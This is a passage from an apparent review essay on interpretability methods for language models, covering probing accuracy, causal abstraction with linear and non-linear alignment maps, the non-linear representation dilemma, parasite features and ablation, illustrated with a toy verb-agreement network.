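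*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reported a similar accuracy ceiling in OLMo-2 1B, using 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps. Linear probes had to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the 16 layers, accuracy rose from 0.586 to 0.942 by step 4,000 and was 0.953 at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson instead proposed measuring how much random noise one can add to the vectors before accuracy drops below 0.6. This noise level fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which looked like a change that accuracy did not reflect.

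Most of that change came from the size of the activations, which differs between layers and checkpoints. The same amount of noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations, the noise level was nearly flat, between 13.8 and 15.0. So a flat accuracy curve may sometimes mean that little is changing, and a replacement measure that keeps changing isn't necessarily measuring how the property is represented.

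Three copies of the model fine-tuned on different texts had similar probe accuracies (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750), but the rescaled measure did separate them. The copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated the least noise (1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87). The 95% interval for its difference from the copy trained on fables and fairy tales ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence that these two copies differ is weak.

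Both models are small, and both papers chose properties that are easy to decode. Accuracy can still rank layers when the property is harder. On OLMo-2, a probe was trained to detect moral differences that depend on several words, such as the difference between lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. Its accuracy levelled off at 0.77 and was highest in layers 8 to 10. Reblitz-Richardson couldn't tell whether the plateau came from the model or the probe.

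### How to check a ranking

Voita and Titov justified codelength with comparisons whose answers they considered obvious. Real tags should be easier to predict than random ones, and trained networks should do better than untrained ones. Accuracy often fails the comparison with random tags, but it ranks trained ELMo above untrained ELMo on all seven tasks at both layers. The online code does too, and the variational code does in 13 of the 14 cases. Passing such easy tests is also weak evidence that a measure ranks close cases like ELMo's two layers correctly, because a measure sensitive to word identity could still pass.

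A practical purpose can determine which ranking is correct. If someone needs a tagger and has the budget to label 500 words, the better layer is the one whose probe tags best after training on 500 words, and an experiment can find it directly. A different layer may be better for someone with 50,000 words.

Removing neurons tests their importance without relying on a probe's score. Wilam set to zero the 5% of neurons that respond most to each Python element. For 16 elements, Wilam then measured how much more this raised the model's loss than zeroing equally many random neurons, at positions where the grammar fixes the next token. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint and 0.40 at the end, although probe accuracy hardly changed. The neurons evidently came to matter more during training. However, Wilam chose them by their responses and not from the probes, so the experiment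 doesn't show which probe-based measure would have reflected the change.

One could test Hewitt and Liang's explanation for ELMo's two layers directly, and with less effort, by scoring the probes only on words that never occur in their training data, where memorised tags can't help. If layer 1 kept its lead on those words, memorised tags could not fully explain it. Reblitz-Richardson ran a test of this kind on the final OLMo-2 model, training a probe on three kinds of sentence and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of the decisive words. The probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that used only word counts.

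## Whether a causal test still needs a limit on complexity

The argument over probe size can also apply to causal tests, which seemed to avoid it because the researcher observes the network's own output and adds no classifier. She still has to decide which part of a vector to change, and she often needs a trained function to find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this function can perform the task itself, much as a probe can. Its co-author Tiago Pimentel was also the first author of the April 2020 paper on mutual information.

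### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. A simple algorithm for verb agreement has one intermediate variable, the subject's grammatical number, and outputs "is" for singular and "are" for plural.

The test consists of swaps, called interchange interventions. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, she replaces the variable's value for the base with its value for the source and computes the output. Then she makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether the network gives the same output. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

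No part of a network is labelled "number", so the swap inside the network needs an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's vector into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher applies the map to the source and base vectors, copies those coordinates from the source to the base, applies the inverse map, and runs the rest of the network on the result.

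Take an invented network with a layer of two neurons. It outputs "are" if their sum is positive and "is" if it is negative.

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Neuron 2 minus neuron 1 | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | is |
| the woman | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | is |
| the men | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | are |
| the women | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The sum of the two neurons encodes number and their difference encodes gender, but neither neuron alone encodes either one. Let "the woman" be the base, with neurons (−2, 0), and "the women" the source, with neurons (0, 2). Copying the source's number into the base should change the verb to "are". If the researcher copies neuron 1, the neurons become (0, 0), and if she copies neuron 2, they become (−2, 2). Both sums are zero, so the network scores both verb forms equally. But if she first maps the neurons to their sum and difference,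 the base becomes (−2, 2) and the source becomes (2, 2). Copying the sum then gives (2, 2), which the inverse map converts to neurons (0, 2), and the network outputs "are".

Researchers score a map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. They calculate it on swaps that they didn't use to train the map.

### Why the map is usually linear

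In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn them. The map is a rotation, z = Qh, where h is the vector and Q is an orthogonal matrix. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. This replaced a brute-force search and can find a variable spread over many neurons.

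The researcher still has to choose how many coordinates to copy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, learn that number by gradient descent too, which made the method practical for larger language models. Training sets can be modest, and Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained their rotations on 10,000 swaps and kept 1,000 for validation and testing.

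Researchers usually choose a rotation because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features in linear subspaces of their vectors. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear encoding. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are not linear, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange on a circle. A researcher who suspects a non-linear encoding has a good reason to try a non-linear map.

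Even a rotation with a perfect score needs interpretation. Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word entails another. They could split the entailment variable into parts that encoded the identities of the two words, but they could not split the equality variable this way. The network may therefore never have computed entailment as a single quantity at that point.

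### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all sentences is.
- Different inputs get different vectors at every layer. They prove this for transformers with random starting weights.
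- At every layer, and for every possible output, some vector would make the network produce that output. Language models with large vocabularies can fail this condition, though apparently they rarely do.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own coordinate and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The invented network shows how the proof works. Suppose someone proposes an odd algorithm for it, with a variable called "match" that is true for "the man" and "the women" and false for "the woman" and "the men". The algorithm outputs "are" if match is true and the subject is feminine, or if match is false and the subject is masculine. This gives the right verb for all four subjects, but copying match from "the man" into "the woman" should produce "are", although both subjects are singular.

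To build a map that passes every such swap:

1. Give each subject its own code and write it in both coordinates. "The man" becomes (1, 1), "the woman" (2, 2), "the men" (3, 3) and "the women" (4, 4). Anyone who knows the code can now work out match from the first coordinate, while the second still identifies the base.
2. Copy the first coordinate from "the man" into "the woman". The result is (1, 2), which belongs to no subject, so the inverse map can send it to any vector not already in use. The odd algorithm requires "are", so send it to neurons (3, 5), whose sum is positive.
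3. Do the same for the other 11 mixed codes, using a different vector each time.

In a real network, there are only countably many mixed codes but uncountably many vectors for each output, so each mixed code can be assigned its own vector that produces the required output. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to produce its usual output for each chosen vector.

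Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. If she drops the restriction, she has no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Alignment with networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned, using three types: the neurons themselves, an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and a reversible neural network, which is non-linear but easy to invert.

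They first repeated one of the original DAS tasks, in which a network receives four short vectors and must determine whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are equal. A small network with three layers of 16 units solved this with over 99% accuracy. With a linear map, the algorithm that computes each equality separately was a good match for the first layers and a much worse one for the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. From the linear results, one would conclude that the two equalities are stored in the early layers, but the non-linear results don't support that conclusion. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

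All three types of map scored about 50% on one algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable before comparing anything. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it matched over 99% of those same swaps, which suggests that it was too small to memorise the full set of 1,280,000. No two of the 1,280,000 inputs checked had the same hidden vector at any layer, so the first vector was probably still recoverable. But the closest hidden vectors for inputs with the same two equalities were only about 0.0003 to 0.0006 apart, while the closest for inputs with different equalities were at least 0.01 apart. So a map of practical size can fail even when the theorem holds.

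The second task used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping its value should change the answer to the other name. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. A non-linear map could match the algorithm to all four trained models, although less accurately for the two smaller ones. It matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

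An untrained network can't pick out the right name, so the map must be doing it. The definition of causal abstraction also rules out these cases, because it requires a match for every pair of base and source, including pairs where both are the same sentence. For those pairs the swap changes nothing, because the inverse map undoes the map, and the untrained network gives its own answer, which will often be wrong. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the untrained network, even if the score on other swaps is 100%. This is why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. A researcher can reject such results by checking the network's ordinary accuracy first, but the check doesn't help with the networks the theorem covers, which do solve the task.

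### Comparison with the 2020 theorem

The April 2020 theorem about BERT also relied on every sentence having its own vectors. Neither theorem depends on how the network learned its task or on how much data it takes to find the function. The 2020 result for a perfect probe is a fact about the language, and the 2025 result for an unrestricted map is one about the task and the algorithm.

An intervention adds a constraint that probing lacks. A probe's prediction never passes through the rest of the network, so a probe can read a property from a layer that the network ignores. A swap in such a layer would not change the network's output, so no map could pass the causal test there. This is why the 2025 theorem needs assumptions about the network's outputs that the 2020 theorem did not. But the constraint applies only to the layer as a whole. The network need not use the part of the vector where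 the map reads the variable, because an unrestricted map can connect an unused part to a used one.

With a linear map, the constraint is much stronger. Under the odd algorithm, copying match from "the man" into "the woman" should give "are", and so should the reverse copy. Under any linear map, a swap adds to the base a fixed matrix times the difference between source and base, so exchanging the two subjects reverses the sign of the addition. If one swap raises the sum from −2 to above zero, the other lowers it below −2, so no linear map can pass both tests. The sensible number algorithm passes with a simple rotation, so here the restriction to linear maps rules out only the absurd one.

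### Keeping the map linear

The simplest reply to the theorem is to use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if the researcher has reason to believe that the features are linear, and they report some evidence in its favour. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including the first, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis but couldn't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

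Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead a causal test. They look for two directions in a network's vectors that the network doesn't connect. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. A linear map can connect them, and a swap then makes the property appear to control the output.

The invented network has such a pair, because it encodes gender but doesn't use it to choose the verb. Suppose the map's first coordinate is neuron 2 minus neuron 1, and its second is neuron 1. "The man" becomes (−2, 0) and "the woman" becomes (2, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives (2, 0), which the inverse map turns into neurons (0, 2), and the network outputs "are". The swap makes it look as if a feminine subject caused the plural verb. A rotation can raise the sum only to zero in this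 network, but it could also produce "are" if the network encoded gender twice as strongly.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions exist and inputs that share the property lie close enough together along the separating direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, the map rotated the whole vector and then applied an invertible linear transformation to two of its coordinates. This made the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia 1B. Rotations alone had some effect but were less reliable.

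English verbs don't agree in gender with their subjects, so the researchers also tested a more plausible variable. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that language models add two-digit numbers using a "carry" variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. If a model uses this variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model is over 99% accurate on such sums. The slightly more flexible map did find it.

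They then checked whether the network uses what the map had found by moving inputs to points all over the map's learned two-dimensional space and recording how the answers changed. The inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ±10 along the other. For ordinary number agreement, where the variable should be real, each input already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. Removing the two dimensions from the vectors lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% (±0.13) after removing random pairs of dimensions. This small drop suggests that the network barely uses the dimensions that the map had matched to the carry. The result isn't conclusive, because language models can compensate for a missing component, and the drop is somewhat larger than the variation among random pairs.

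Researchers disagree about whether such a map is misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar effect, in which a swap worked through a direction that the network normally leaves unused. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't necessarily wrong, because a faithful representation need not line up neatly with what later layers read. Sutter, Yao and colleagues answer that their own objection doesn't depend on unused directions, because it is that the map connects two things the network keeps separate. That seems right for gender and verb number. It is harder to be sure about the carry, because the two directions concern the same sum and the evidence comes mostly from the ablation.

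### New inputs, unusual vectors and the price of a map

A different reply is to test the map on new inputs, since a lookup table can't help with inputs it doesn't contain. Researchers already score maps on held-out swaps, but a new swap can contain old words. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried the name task with different names in the training and test sets, and the non-linear map scored low on the test set. When the names overlapped, maps generalised well even for untrained networks. As with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the test set needs new words as well as new sentences.

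Testing on new words should expose a map that memorises, but it is less likely to expose one like the gender map, which uses a real regularity in the vectors. The gender map would treat a new feminine noun like the old ones as long as the network encodes the noun's gender in the same direction. The maps for gender and for the carry both worked on held-out test sets.

One could also check whether the swap produces vectors that the network would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. This check would detect the lookup table in the invented network, which sends mixed codes to vectors such as (3, 5), but it would miss the gender map, because the swapped vector, (0, 2), is the vector for "the women". Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn that this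 could happen in real models.

The remaining reply is to account for the map's complexity, as the probing researchers did with codelength, control tasks and Pareto frontiers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues mention all three and note that Arora and colleagues had applied Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction in 2024. Their own results are a rough version of a Pareto comparison. On the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training, the four-layer map dipped at step 1,000, and maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The complexity a map needed therefore fell as the model learned, as a sensible measure of alignment should show. But the number of layers is a crude measure of complexity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues give no rule for deciding when a map is too complex.

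A complexity limit also wouldn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

### What ablation avoids

Amnesic probing deletes a property, so it needs no alignment map. The researcher uses labelled vectors to choose which directions to remove, and she doesn't train anything to make the network produce a particular output. She therefore can't fit the intervention to her hypothesis as she could with an unrestricted map. In the carry experiment, ablation raised doubts about a variable that had passed the swap tests.

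Ablation still requires a decision about complexity, because erasing a property only hides it from some class of probes. LEACE only hides a property from linear probes, so using it to remove match from the invented network would change nothing, just as it can't remove the XOR of two bits. The verbs would stay correct whether or not the network used match. A more flexible eraser could remove match, but it could also remove more of the other information in the vectors.
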